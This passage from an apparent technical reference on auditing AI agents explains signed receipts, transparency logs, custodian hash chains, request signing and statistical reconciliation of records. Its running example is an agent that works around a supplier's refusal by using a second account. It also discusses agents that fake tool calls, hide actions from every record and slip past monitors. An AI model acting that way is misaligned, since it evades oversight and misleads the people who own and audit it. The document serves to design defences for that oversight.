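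Even a record with no readable content can reveal information. An entry in a public log shows that an interaction took place and roughly when. Sello also leaves a hash of the access token and a key identifier for the service unencrypted. Anyone reading the log could therefore count the supplier's receipts for one token and see a customer's orders rise before Christmas, without knowing who the customer was.

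Trace IDs are a more difficult problem because the information that helps an auditor also exposes the user. If the agent restocked everything in a single task, the trace ID that connected the two flour orders would also connect them to the bakery's butter and packaging orders from other companies. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service where nobody needs to connect activity across services. The flour supplier could still match its own two orders, but if the agent had responded to the refusal by going to a second supplier, neither company's record would connect the two requests.

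### How much to collect and who may see it

Chan and colleagues argue that some harms from agents may become apparent only over a long period or across many cases. In one of their examples, an agent screens and interviews job applicants and decides whom to hire, and its bias becomes clear only when someone looks at many companies together. They also suggest that agents could subtly favour their developers' interests, much as large online platforms favour their own products. A month of orders at one supplier would be unlikely to reveal such a pattern. This supports collecting records widely and keeping them for years, since nobody can record an event after the fact.

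Most agent requests are ordinary, so wide collection exposes every user to find a few problems. A large store of records also attracts thieves and can give power to whoever controls it. Chan and colleagues discuss how monitoring affects privacy and the concentration of power. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that protecting evidence better tends to mean keeping more records for longer, which conflicts with data minimisation, the principle of collecting and keeping no more personal data than a purpose requires. They would apply tamper protection only to the records an audit opinion depends on.

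The case for wide collection is stronger for results, times and links to earlier attempts than for full content. These fields can reveal repeated workarounds while exposing relatively little about the owner. Full content exposes much more and is useful mainly for investigating particular incidents. A supplier could keep the basic fields for every agent order, and keep full content only for refused orders and any that resembled them, perhaps for 30 days unless someone opened an investigation. The drawback is that the supplier would probably not keep the content of a harmful order of a kind nobody had anticipated.

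Receivers' records have no established retention period. GitHub lets its enterprise customers view the past 180 days of Copilot's activity, which is close to the six-month minimum that the EU AI Act sets for deployers' logs of high-risk systems. Six months would be long enough to settle most disputes over a flour invoice but too short to detect gradual effects on hiring. To detect those effects, a receiver could keep monthly totals after deleting the individual records.

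Access rules can also undermine the purpose of a record. Sello lets only the owner read a receipt, which protects the bakery from competitors but would equally protect an owner who was using an agent for fraud. Figuera suggests an extension, which nobody has built, where services would also encrypt receipts to a regulator's key so that the regulator could read them during an audit without the owner's cooperation.

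An auditor often needs only part of a record. Kühlewind and Birkholz list a search interface for auditors, with privacy controls, as a possible work item for their architecture. To check whether the stock-keeping agent had used only the main account, an auditor would need the account, time and result of each order, and the evidence that the agent placed it. The supplier could withhold the quantities and prices.

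## Signed receipts and independent custody of records

The stock-keeping firm does not control the flour supplier's record of the two orders, but the supplier could edit or delete that record before an auditor asks for it. Signed receipts are a proposed remedy. The supplier would sign a short statement about each order when handling it and send the statement to a public log that neither company runs.

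### Signatures and transparency logs

To sign records digitally, a supplier keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature from each record, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record. Changing one character of the record makes the check fail. A valid signature shows which key signed the record, but not whether the record is true, and the supplier can still sign a different version later.

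Key pairs can also keep a message secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

A transparency log makes it hard to replace a signed record with another version. It is an append-only public record, and most such logs use a Merkle tree, which reduces the whole log to a single hash called the root. For a log with four entries, A to D, where H is the hash function and + joins two hashes together:

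root = H( H( H(A) + H(B) ) + H( H(C) + H(D) ) )

To prove that A is in the log, the log's operator supplies H(B) and the combined hash of C and D. Anyone who has A can then recompute the root and compare it with the published one. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to this inclusion proof, so the proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The proof is useful only if everyone sees the same root. A dishonest log operator could show the bakery a version that includes the 09:16 order and show an auditor a version without it. Independent witnesses can make this harder by signing each new root after checking that the new log extends the old one. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, warns that proof of registration does not rule out conflicting versions unless someone also monitors the log and checks that successive versions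 are consistent.

Transparency logs already exist for the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. In June 2026 the IETF published a general architecture for such logs, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), as a proposed standard. It is mainly used for statements about software, such as security test results. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, compare registering a statement to notarizing it. They caution that transparency makes dishonest parties easier to hold to account but doesn't prevent them from signing false statements. In SCITT, a "receipt" is the log's proof that it registered a statement. Figuera uses the same word for a service's signed statement about an agent's action.

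### How Sello works

Figuera published Sello as a draft in May 2026. He compares it to Apple's Find My network, in which passing iPhones report the location of a lost tag in a form that only the tag's owner can decrypt. In Sello, the services an agent calls have the role of the iPhones. The design assumes an attacker who controls the agent and all of the operator's systems but has neither the services' signing keys nor the owner's private key.

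The bakery first creates a key pair. Whoever issues the agent's access token puts the bakery's public key inside the token and signs it. When the agent presents the token with an order, the supplier takes six steps:

1. It checks the issuer's signature on the token and reads the bakery's public key.
2. It accepts or refuses the order.
3. It writes the body of the receipt, including hashes of the request and reply and a status such as "denied".
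4. It encrypts the body with the bakery's public key.
5. It adds a readable header, which identifies its own signing key, the token's hash and the log, and signs the whole package.
6. It submits the package to a log named in the token, or to one of its own choice if the token names none.

The log stores the receipt and returns an inclusion proof.

The token contains the bakery's key because the supplier has no directory of agents' owners, and an agent that supplied the key separately could substitute another. Altering the key in the token would invalidate the issuer's signature. But this protection depends on an honest issuer, and Figuera doesn't list the issuer's signing key among those the attacker lacks. If the supplier accepted tokens issued by the stock-keeping firm, the firm could put its own public key in one. The bakery then couldn't read receipts for orders placed with that token.

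To reconstruct what the agent did, the bakery works through four steps:

1. It hashes the token and asks each log it trusts for entries with that hash.
2. It checks that each entry names the log that returned it, and tests the inclusion proof against a root that witnesses have signed.
3. It looks up the supplier's public key in a registry of services and checks the signature.
4. It decrypts the body with its private key.

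The bakery could do this even if the stock-keeping firm had gone out of business, but it would need an exact copy of every token the agent used. If the main and catering accounts had separate tokens and the bakery searched only for the main account's, it would find the refusal at 09:14 and miss the order at 09:16. To find receipts for a token it had never seen, the bakery would have to download the log and try its private key on every entry, which would work only if that token contained the bakery's public key.

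Some attempts would leave no receipt, because a supplier that cannot verify a token has no trustworthy key for encrypting the receipt. An agent could therefore try nine forged tokens before presenting a valid one, and the bakery would learn only of the last attempt, although the supplier's ordinary server log could show all ten.

A working implementation, the Sello package for Python, was released in June 2026. It lets a service create and submit receipts, which the owner reads with a separate command-line tool. Sello's documentation lists checking proofs from Rekor, an existing public transparency log, as future work. For now, the registry of services is a file signed by one trusted operator.

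### What the benchmarks measured

A complete Sello receipt is 467 bytes whatever the size of the order, because its body holds only hashes of the request and reply. In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28. The slowest 1% took more than about 1.5 milliseconds to create and 1.0 to verify. At the median speed, a supplier handling 10,000 agent orders a day would use less than five seconds of processor time a day creating receipts.

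All measurements come from one Apple laptop that was running other work at the time. The headline figures summarise ten runs of 1,000 receipts each. The log was a mock inside the test program, so the figures exclude network delay and the time a public log takes to add an entry.

Figuera argues that this delay doesn't have to slow the agent down, because a service can reply first and submit the receipt in the background. However, if the supplier's server crashes after accepting an order but before submitting the receipt, the bakery gets flour with no matching receipt. The benchmarks are good evidence that the cryptography takes little computation, but they don't cover the storage the receipts need. A service handling 1,000 calls per second would add about 40 gigabytes to the log each day.

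### Who can read a receipt

Sello serves the owner, so an auditor needs the bakery's cooperation to use its receipts. The decrypted text alone is not enough, because the supplier signs the encrypted body, and an auditor who cannot decrypt that body cannot confirm that the text came from that receipt. According to Sello's documentation, an owner can delegate a viewer key for this purpose. The owner can still hand over the receipts for one token and not mention another.

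The second key that Figuera suggests for regulators would remove the need for the owner's consent. Services would look up the key in an official registry. He doesn't explain how the regulator would find the relevant receipts without the owner's tokens, short of trying its key on the whole log. Until someone builds this extension, a body monitoring many agents through Sello would need permission from every owner.

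### When the operator writes the record

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a different division of work, in which the operator writes and signs the record and an independent custodian keeps it. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft that has no formal standing at the IETF and expires on 15 October 2026.

The operator must create one record for every "material action", such as a payment, a contract or access to regulated data. Each record has a sequence number and a hash that links it to the previous record. The operator submits the records to a custodian, which must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. The custodian rejects a record if its number or hash does not fit the chain, or if the operator captured it more than 300 seconds before submitting it. It acknowledges each record it accepts with a signed receipt. An auditor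 can later verify the chain without the operator's help and without reading the records' contents.

Suppose the stock-keeping firm submits its record of the second flour order to the custodian at 09:17. If a dispute starts in June, the firm cannot change its record without contradicting the custodian's copy. The record can also include information the supplier never sees, such as a hash of the agent's reasoning. If the firm later produces the reasoning, the auditor can hash it and check that the result matches the hash in the record.

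Custody begins only when the operator submits a record, so it doesn't make the original observation independent. If the firm falsely records that the agent used the main account at 09:16, the custodian will preserve that false statement. Emirdag defines evidence as showing what someone recorded and that nobody has altered it since, not that the recorded action was correct or legal.

The draft overstates how well sequence numbers reveal omissions. Emirdag expects a gap in the numbers to reveal suppression even if an attacker has compromised the software that captures the agent's actions. But a gap appears only if a record disappears after receiving its number. If the software never captures the 09:16 order, the next order takes the next number and there is no gap. The draft allows either the operator or the custodian to assign the numbers, and both options have this problem.

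Toraman points out that hash chains also fail to reveal a record missing from the end, although they reveal one missing between two others. An auditor can detect a shortened chain by asking the custodian for the latest number, but only if the custodian is honest. Emirdag acknowledges that an operator and a custodian could invent or suppress records together. Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, has a commercial interest in the proposal. It publishes the record format openly in Emirdag's *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (2026) but keeps its custody infrastructure proprietary.

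Other schemes also sign records on the operator's side. In *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025), a software wrapper around the agent signs a record of each tool call, and small auditing models compare these records with a written specification of what the agent may do. In 150 test episodes, the system took an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for ordinary log monitoring. However, the reported results are inconsistent. Those averages imply a 45% reduction in detection time, but the text gives 12.4%. The false-alarm rate is 9% in the results table and under 7% in the text.

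Gupta argues that an agent cannot act undetected because every valid tool call must go through the wrapper. This assumes that the operator has closed every other route. The subagent bug in Anthropic's monitoring suggests that this is hard to do.

The same format can sometimes produce either an operator log or a receiver-side record. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) specifies a signed record of whether a policy allowed an agent to use a tool. According to Figuera, the accompanying software sits between the agent and the tool server and signs records on behalf of whoever runs it. The stock-keeping firm could run it to record its own decisions, or the flour supplier could run it to record the requests it received.

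Figuera compared Sello with seven other schemes on four properties: signing by the receiver, encryption to the owner, a public log and lookup by the owner. He scored Sello as having all four and each of the others as fully having at most one. His scoring seems harsh on Signet, which he marks as lacking receiver-side signing even though he describes how its tool server signs responses with its own key. Signet has a different weakness, according to Sello's documentation, because it keeps the receipts in storage the operator controls.

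| Scheme | Who signs the record | Who keeps it | What the operator could still do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operator log | Often nobody | The operator | Omit, invent, edit or delete entries |
| Gupta's wrapper | Software on the operator's side | The operator | Bypass the wrapper, or sign new versions if it controls the key |
| Emirdag's draft | The operator | An independent custodian | Omit or misstate an action before submitting the record |
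| Signet | The tool server signs its response | The operator | Withhold or delete receipts |
| Sello | The receiver | A public log | Send the agent to services that issue no receipts |

Emirdag's scheme and Sello would both probably reach grade 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's evidence scale, because an outsider would hold something that exposes later changes to the records. This is an inference from the grade definitions, and for Sello it assumes a log with independent witnesses. Sello's software also works with a service's own log server, which could offer much less protection.

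Grade 3 requires protection against someone who invents a record before signing it. Emirdag's scheme does not stop the operator from doing so. Sello prevents the operator from forging the supplier's receipt, but it does not stop the supplier from signing a false one. The two records would therefore get the same grade even though the operator wrote one and an outside company wrote the other.

### Comparing the operator's log with the receipts

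An auditor can learn more by comparing the operator's log with the receipts than by reading either alone. Figuera suggests this comparison, known as reconciliation, but has not built a tool for it. Toraman refers to a separate draft for a system that would collect statements from different sources about one action and report a verdict on each source.

Suppose the stock-keeping firm's log for March lists 30 calls to suppliers that issue receipts, and the bakery finds 28 receipts. The auditor pairs them by token, time and request hash, and finds 27 matches, three calls that appear only in the log and one that appears only in a receipt.

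| Where the action appears | Innocent explanation | Suspicious explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both | The agent placed the order and both companies recorded it | The two companies invented the order together | Delivery and payment |
| Only in the operator's log | The request never arrived, or the supplier failed to submit a receipt | The agent faked the call, or the supplier withheld the receipt | The supplier's server log and a full copy of the public log |
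| Only in a receipt | A crash erased the operator's entry, or a person used the token | The operator hid the order, someone stole the token, or the supplier invented the order | The sender's network address, delivery and payment |
| In neither | The agent did nothing | The agent acted outside the logged path through a service that issues no receipts | Bank statements and the records of other services |

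A match is good evidence that the order took place, but it does not show whether the bakery had authorised it. If the times and tokens match but the hashes of the request differ, the two companies may disagree about what was ordered, or they may have formatted the same order differently before hashing it.

When a call appears only in the operator's log, the agent may have faked it, as some apparently did in the Hugging Face break-in. But a network failure, a crash at the supplier or a faulty search index could produce the same mismatch, so Figuera goes too far when he writes that either the agent is lying or the service is colluding. As long as no services issue receipts, every call will appear only in the operator's log.

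The unmatched receipt deserves the most attention. If it is for the 09:16 order and the supplier is honest, the operator's log is incomplete. The gap may be accidental, like those that container resets left in the Hugging Face records.

However, a dishonest supplier that has seen the agent's token can write a valid receipt for an order nobody placed. It could then bill the bakery for another forty sacks. Sello merges duplicate receipts only if they have the same signing key, token, action and hashes and the same time to the second, so a copy with a later time would count as a new order. A signature from the agent on each request would help the bakery reject fake receipts, but Sello does not require one.

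Actions missing from both records are the hardest to assess. Ecologists estimate how many animals they failed to see by comparing two surveys, and the same method gives a figure for the bakery:

estimated actions in neither record = (log only × receipt only) ÷ matched = (3 × 1) ÷ 27 ≈ 0.1

The formula assumes that an action missing from one record is no more likely than any other action to be missing from the second. If that holds, this result would mean that probably nothing is missing. But an agent that wanted to avoid detection would try to keep its actions out of both records, so the estimate could be close to zero even when the agent was hiding a great deal.

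It also matters which party discloses its records first. If the stock-keeping firm saw the receipts before disclosing its log, it could add the missing order to the log. Independent custody would prevent this by locking the operator's log before the comparison. Emirdag's custodian and Figuera's receipts could therefore work well together, although nobody appears to have combined them.

### What a set of receipts can miss

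An agent leaves no receipts if it acts only through services that do not issue them. Figuera calls this Sello's most fundamental limitation, because the owner cannot distinguish an idle agent from one active elsewhere. He suggests that selected services could issue "heartbeat" receipts every few seconds during a session, so that a gap would show that receipts were being suppressed. Because the operator could block the heartbeats too, Figuera proposes sending some directly to the owner as a partial fix. Even an unbroken series of heartbeats would not show whether the agent had also used a website outside the scheme.

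A public log can also return an incomplete set of receipts. If twenty receipts match the bakery's token and the log returns ten, each of the ten will still pass every check. The log's operator may have withheld the others, the search index may have missed them, or they may be in a different log. Rekor may need additional infrastructure before owners can search it by token hash.

Figuera describes three solutions. The log could sign a statement that its answer includes every match up to a certain log size, the owner could download and search the whole log, or services could submit each receipt to several independent logs. The current version of Sello provides none of these, and all three would recover only receipts that a service had submitted. Sello's receipts have no sequence numbers, so if the supplier never submitted its receipt for the 09:14 refusal, the remaining receipts would show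 no gap.

Sello cannot detect when the operator colludes with every service an agent calls, but if at least one service is honest, the owner may be able to compare receipts. For example, if a flour purchase involves both a supplier and a payment company, a receipt from only one of them would be suspicious. Figuera presents this comparison as an additional safeguard and offers no cryptographic guarantee.

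Encryption also leaves some information visible to the operator. The stock-keeping firm has the agent's token, so it can compute the hash and look up how many receipts exist and when they entered the log. It could use this to decide which orders it can safely leave out of its own log. Emirdag's scheme exposes the agent's identifier, action times and sequence numbers to anyone with access to the chain's metadata, and Emirdag recommends controlling access to it as strictly as to the records.

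Someone who steals the supplier's signing key can forge its receipts. When the supplier discovers the theft, the registry lists the key as revoked from a certain time, and owners reject any receipt logged from then on. Figuera uses the log's clock for this because a thief can put any timestamp in the receipt. Forgeries logged before the revocation time remain valid. The registry could backdate the revocation to the moment of the theft, but owners would then also reject the supplier's genuine receipts logged since the theft. An owner may not learn of a revocation immediately, because Sello allows copies of the registry to be up to 24 hours old.

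If the bakery loses its private key, it can never read its past receipts again. Anyone who steals the key can read all of them, because the encrypted copies are public.

### Why a service would issue receipts

Figuera puts adoption of signed receipts in 2026 at zero. No law requires services to issue them, and he sees no commercial pressure or customer demand for them. Receipts could also hurt the companies that sign them. If the bakery had a receipt signed by the supplier, the supplier would find it much harder to deny having accepted an order at a certain time.

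Figuera suggests a legal mandate as one way to change this, and expects adoption to follow if the EU specifies a receipt format for meeting the AI Act's logging duties. But those duties apply to companies that provide or deploy high-risk systems. The flour supplier does neither, so a standard format would not oblige it to sign anything. Legislators would have to create a new duty for receivers and decide whether it should cover every small business with an ordering API.

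Owners might also trust a service more if it issues receipts, and pay a higher price for it. The bakery would need to value a verifiable record enough to pay more for flour. Figuera expects this to develop slowly, because owners would first have to understand what receipts are for.

Payment companies could move faster. Several are developing ways for agents to pay for goods and services, and Figuera suggests that they could settle only transactions that come with a receipt. A supplier would then issue receipts to get paid, even if the bakery didn't know about them. This rule would not cover actions that involve no payment, such as changing code in a public repository. The supplier would also have no payment-related reason to sign a receipt for an order it refused. The bakery would get a receipt for the 09:16 order but perhaps none for the 09:14 refusal, and without a record of the refusal,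 the 09:16 order looks like an ordinary purchase.

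## Making records comparable across websites, APIs and other services

Suppose the flour supplier and a payment company both recorded the 09:16 order. The supplier's entry names the catering account and forty sacks, while the payment company's has a card number and an amount. An auditor can combine the entries only if something ties both to the same agent and purchase. To judge whether this agent behaves worse than another, the auditor also needs both companies to use words such as "refused" to mean the same thing, and to count ordinary sessions as well as bad ones.

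### How a receiver recognises an agent

A receiver has five main kinds of evidence that a visitor is an agent, and each makes its own errors.

| Evidence | What it can identify | Who gets counted by mistake | Which agents it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the request | The software the sender claims to be | Any program that copies the name | Those that give an ordinary browser's name |
| Network address | The organisation that lists the address as its own | Other programs at the same address | Those running on a user's own computer |
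| Access token | The account that holds the token | People who share the token | Those that use a person's login |
| Signature | A web address that publishes the matching key | Anyone who reuses a captured signature before it expires | Those that do not sign |
| Behaviour | Whether the visitor acts like a program | People who click unusually fast or use assistive software | Those that work at a human pace |

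Most programs name themselves in the User-Agent header, a line of text sent with each web request. This name is easy to copy and may reveal little about the program. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) gives the example of an honest agent that uses the Chromium browser and wants websites to treat it as Chromium so that pages display properly.

Network addresses are harder to copy but can also mislead. A cloud company owns the addresses its customers use, and an agent's operator may list some of them as its own. There is little evidence linking that list to the firm renting the machines. The operator could buy a dedicated block of addresses, but these are expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

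Access tokens work well between companies that already deal with each other. The supplier could give the stock-keeping agent its own token and record every order placed with that token. Meunier and Major consider this impractical for an agent that visits the whole web, because the agent would have to share a secret with every site, and replacing those secrets gets harder as their number grows.

Without any of this evidence, a receiver can look at how fast a visitor clicks or the order in which it loads pages. These signs may suggest that the visitor is a program, but they seldom show whose it is. When agents are rare, false alarms can also make up a large share of detections. If agents account for 2,000 of a website's 100,000 sessions, a detector that catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of human sessions will flag 1,900 agent sessions and 980 human ones. About a third of the sessions recorded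 as agents would then be human.

### Signed web requests

The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is developing a way for agents to sign their requests. Its draft, by Meunier of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and Major of Google, is dated 1 September 2026 and replaced their individual draft from August. They intend it to become a standard, but it is still a working document and expires on 5 March 2027 unless someone updates it. Some agents already sign requests this way, since the draft allows for software that still sends an older form of one header.

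If the stock-keeping firm adopted the scheme, an order would involve four steps:

1. The firm publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent's software signs parts of the request, and adds that web address, the key's identifier and the signature's expiry time.
3. The supplier fetches the keys from the address, unless it has a recent copy, and checks the signature.
4. The supplier records the web address as the agent's identifier.

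The supplier needs no prior agreement with the firm. The address also stays the same when the firm replaces its keys, so the supplier can recognise a returning agent. But the supplier must look up each key together with the address that published it. Otherwise, an agent could sign with its own key, claim someone else's address and pass the check.

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator whose address has a bad record can switch to a new one. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the scheme to let honest agents identify themselves to websites.

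The signature may also cover as little of the request as the name of the website and the address where the keys are. Anyone who captured such a request could reuse its signature for a different request to the same website until the signature expired, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. The body of the request has no protection unless the agent adds a digest of it and signs that too. A minimal signature on the 09:16 order would therefore be good evidence that the stock-keeping firm's software had contacted the supplier within the past day, but not that it had asked for forty sacks. To make the signature useful to an auditor, the supplier should record which parts of the request it covered and keep a copy of the public key, because operators delete old keys from their directories.

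Operators decide how precisely their signatures identify an agent. If the stock-keeping firm signs for all its agents with one address, the supplier cannot tell them apart. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys and directories for agents that an operator wants to distinguish. A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a card stating an agent's identity, purpose and expected number of requests. A website could compare the card with what the agent does, although the card is only a claim.

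Signing is voluntary, so if careful operators sign and careless ones do not, a record limited to signed requests will make agents look better behaved than they are. The draft deliberately provides no way for websites to share their assessments of an agent, so comparing agents across services would need a separate arrangement.

### How one act looks on four services

Even when every service recognises the agent, each one logs events in the terms of its own business. If an agent is refused and tries again by another route, the services involved may therefore describe the two attempts differently.

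| Service | How the refusal appears | How the second attempt appears | Why the record may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | A page with an error message | A new form submission, perhaps in a new browser session | The server may log both pages as successfully delivered |
| API | An error code and a reason | The same call with a different token | The two calls may look like two customers |
| Code repository | A rejected change to a protected branch, the main copy of the code | The same change on a separate branch | Using a separate branch may be the correct procedure |
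| Payment system | A declined payment with a reason code | The same amount on another card, or two smaller payments | People often do this for ordinary reasons |

Counting every retry as a workaround would produce many false accusations. Under the Web Bot Auth draft, for example, a website that requires a signature should answer an unsigned request with the code 403 ("forbidden"). An agent that then signs the request and resends it is following the website's instructions. But a 403 could also mean that the customer may not place the order at all. The code 429 ("too many requests") usually means that the sender should slow down, but the draft also lets a website use it to request a new signature.

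A common vocabulary therefore has to separate a final refusal from a request for something more. A service should also be able to apply every term from its own records, without knowing the agent's instructions. For example, "sent by another route after a refusal" is a suitable term but "workaround" is not, because the bakery may have approved the second account without the service knowing. The terms below follow these two rules. They are suggested for this reference, and no standard uses them.

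| Field | Terms |
|---|---|
| Action | Read, create, change, delete, pay, change access |
| Outcome | Accepted, refused, challenged, failed, pending |
| Relation to an earlier attempt | None found, repeated unchanged, altered, sent by another route |

"Challenged" means that the service required something more, such as a signature or a person's confirmation. "Failed" covers crashes and timeouts, after which a retry is normal. The supplier would record the 09:14 order as "create, refused, none found" and the 09:16 order as "create, accepted, sent by another route". The payment company would record "pay, accepted, none found". Both companies' records would be correct; they differ because the payment company never saw the refusal.

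General terms lose detail. "Create" covers both ordering flour and commenting on a blog, and "refused" does not show whether a purchase was refused because of a credit limit or a ban on automated purchases. Each service should therefore record its own reason code next to the common term. An auditor can then compare services using the common terms and check the services' own codes when a difference needs explaining.

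### What tracing standards cover

Software companies already have standards for recording one task as it passes through many programs, but they designed them mainly to find faults in their own systems. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes naming conventions for these records, including standard names for generative AI details such as the model, the agent, the tool it called and the amount of text it processed. These suit the stock-keeping firm, which can see all of these details, but the supplier usually sees none unless the firm passes them on.

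OpenTelemetry's conventions for web servers are closer to what a receiver can observe, including the type of request, the address and the status code. They provide no way for the supplier to record that an order came back through a second account, or the supplier's confidence about who sent it. Srikumar and Nguyen's proposed common format for agent traces has the same emphasis as the generative AI conventions. It would list the model called, the tools used and the data accessed, with privacy protections built in from the start.

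W3C Trace Context, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for connecting records, defines a header that carries a 32-character identifier for the whole task and a 16-character identifier for the step that sent the request. Like the trace ID described earlier, the task identifier could connect the two flour orders. A payment company could connect its own record too, if the supplier passed the identifier on.

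The header does not identify the agent, the owner or the permission in force. Kühlewind and Birkholz think Trace Context could be a basis for auditing agents, and want to extend it to include identity, delegation and authorisation. They would also let an operator encrypt the task identifier so that only a chosen auditor could use it to link records. Otherwise, every service that receives the identifier could learn something about the size and structure of the customer's wider task.

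The header includes no proof that its contents are true. An agent's software could start a new identifier after each refusal, which would separate the requests an auditor wants to connect. Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign extra headers, so it could sign this one to show that the identifier came from its own software. But programs that take part in tracing rewrite the header when they forward a request, which would break the signature.

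Cost is another obstacle, because services may not want to keep a record of every request. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend borrowing from cybersecurity, where companies cut costs by logging a sample of traffic, such as one in every 1,000 packets. That works for measuring how busy a network is, but it would lose almost all evidence of retries. If the supplier had a one in 1,000 chance of keeping each request, it would have a one in a million chance of keeping both flour orders. A service that has to sample should select sessions and keep every request in them or, better, select customers and keep every request they make that day.

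### Comparing two agents

Suppose two services have adopted the same vocabulary and recorded the sessions in which two agents broke their rules. One service sets many limits on what agents may do, and the other sets few.

| Agent | Strict service | Open service | All sessions | Equal weight for each service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 360 of 9,000 (4.0%) | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 3.65% | 2.25% |
| Y | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 90 of 9,000 (1.0%) | 1.4% | 3.0% |

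X has the lower rate on each service, but its overall rate is more than twice Y's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because each overall rate weights the agent's rate on a service by the share of its sessions there:

X: 0.9 × 4.0% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 3.65%

Y: 0.1 × 5.0% + 0.9 × 1.0% = 1.4%

X did 90% of its work on the service where agents most often break rules, while Y did 10% of its work there. Weighting the two services equally for both agents removes the effect of this difference and gives rule-breaking rates of 2.25% for X and 3.0% for Y. Equal weights are reasonable here because each service had 10,000 sessions in total.

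X is better on both services, so it leads under any mix of the two, as long as both agents get the same mix. The gap ranges from half a percentage point to a full point. When each agent is better on a different service, the weights can change which one leads. If Y had broken the open service's rules in only 0.3% of sessions, for example, X would lead only if the strict service had more than a sixth of the weight. A single ranking would then depend on the monitor's judgement about which service matters more, so the monitor should also publish the rate for each service.

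The gaps between the two agents could also be due to chance. If the agents were equally good, a gap as large as the one on either service would occur more than one time in ten with these numbers of sessions. The reversal is a good reason not to compare overall totals, but the figures are only modest evidence that X is the better agent.

The sessions themselves may not be comparable. If X's operator changed its software to split each session into five shorter ones, the agent's rate on the strict service would fall from 4.0% to 0.8% even though it broke the same 360 rules. Services can reduce this problem by counting tasks or customer-days instead of sessions, if they can identify them.

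A better denominator is often the number of opportunities to misbehave. Suppose that every broken rule was an attempt to bypass a refusal, and that X met 1,800 refusals on the strict service and 25 on the open one. X would have tried to bypass 20% of refusals on both services, so the eightfold difference in its rate of broken rules per session would come entirely from how often each service refused it. To calculate the rate per refusal, the services also have to record refusals that the agent accepted, which nobody would think to report as incidents.

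### Estimating what nobody recorded

Rates also depend on events that no service noticed. If two sources cover the same activity, the overlap between their lists can give an estimate, by the method already applied to the bakery's receipts. Suppose that one source lists 200 rule-breaking events, another lists 150, and 100 events appear on both lists. The second source found 100 of the first source's 200 events, or half. If it also found half of all events, its 150 are half of the total:

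estimated total = (200 × 150) ÷ 100 = 300

The two lists together contain 250 different events, which leaves an estimated 50 that neither source recorded. Even under ideal conditions, chance could easily move the estimated total of 300 by about 24 in either direction.

As with the receipts, the calculation works only if the two sources are independent, and services that rely on the same evidence are not. For example, a website may have a company that handles its traffic, such as Cloudflare, check the signatures on requests. If both compile their lists from signed requests, neither will list an agent that does not sign. If unsigned agents were responsible for another 500 events, the three counts would be the same, and the estimate would still be 300 when the true total was 800.

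Copying has a similar effect. If the second source had taken some entries from the first, the overlap might rise to 140 and the estimate would fall to 214. The combined lists would hold 210 different events, so almost nothing would appear to be missing. When sources divide the work between them, the estimate is too high instead. If the second source tended to skip events that the first had already reported, the overlap might fall to 50 and the estimate would rise to 600.

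Poor identifiers also inflate the estimated total. If the auditor failed to recognise 20 of the 100 shared events as the same, the estimate would be 375. A third source can help the auditor detect dependence between the other two, but not events that all three miss for the same reason.

### A precedent from derivatives trading

The EU has tried to collect two records of the same event on a very large scale. Its EMIR regulation covers derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. Both parties to a derivative generally have to report it to a trade repository, a company that collects reports for regulators. Repositories then pair the two reports and check whether their contents match.

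For years, the contents of the reports often did not match. In February 2019, repositories paired 86% of reports on average but matched only 40%, according to A-Team Insight. FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* describes this as probably the first official matching rate since the rules took effect in 2014. The figure became public only after a freedom-of-information request.

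Pairing has improved since new rules took effect in 2024. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which oversees the repositories, found in its *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) that the share of open contracts without a paired report fell from around 30% in mid-2024 to between 10 and 12% at the end of 2025. In 2025, 184,000 parties reported 13.8 billion events, according to ESMA's slides on the report.

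ESMA's *Data quality dashboard for EMIR* (2025) limits these percentages to contracts that both parties must report. Otherwise, every contract with a party that had no duty to report would look like a missing record. A monitor of AI agents would similarly have to exclude services that had never agreed to keep records. ESMA also revises its indicators at most once a year, because frequent changes would make it hard to compare results over time.

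ESMA attributes much of the improvement to a common electronic format and standard product identifiers. National regulators also contacted 86 reporting firms about 228 problems, and a year later the number of misreported contracts had fallen by at least half in 149 of those cases. ESMA largely attributes those reductions to the regulators' follow-up. The figures do not show how much the common format would have improved reporting without it.

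ESMA acknowledges that when a report is missing or inconsistent, regulators often cannot tell in advance which party made the mistake and may have to question both. The same would be true if the supplier's record contained an order that was missing from the stock-keeping firm's log.

Two matching reports may also be less independent than they appear. Other firms rely on clearing houses, which stand between the two parties to a trade, and on their member firms for contract identifiers and valuations, but ESMA found that clearing houses and their members often reported inconsistently. If one party copies a wrong valuation from the other, the reports will match and both will be wrong. Similarly, if a supplier filled in its record from the agent's own description of an order, the two records would match even if the description was wrong.

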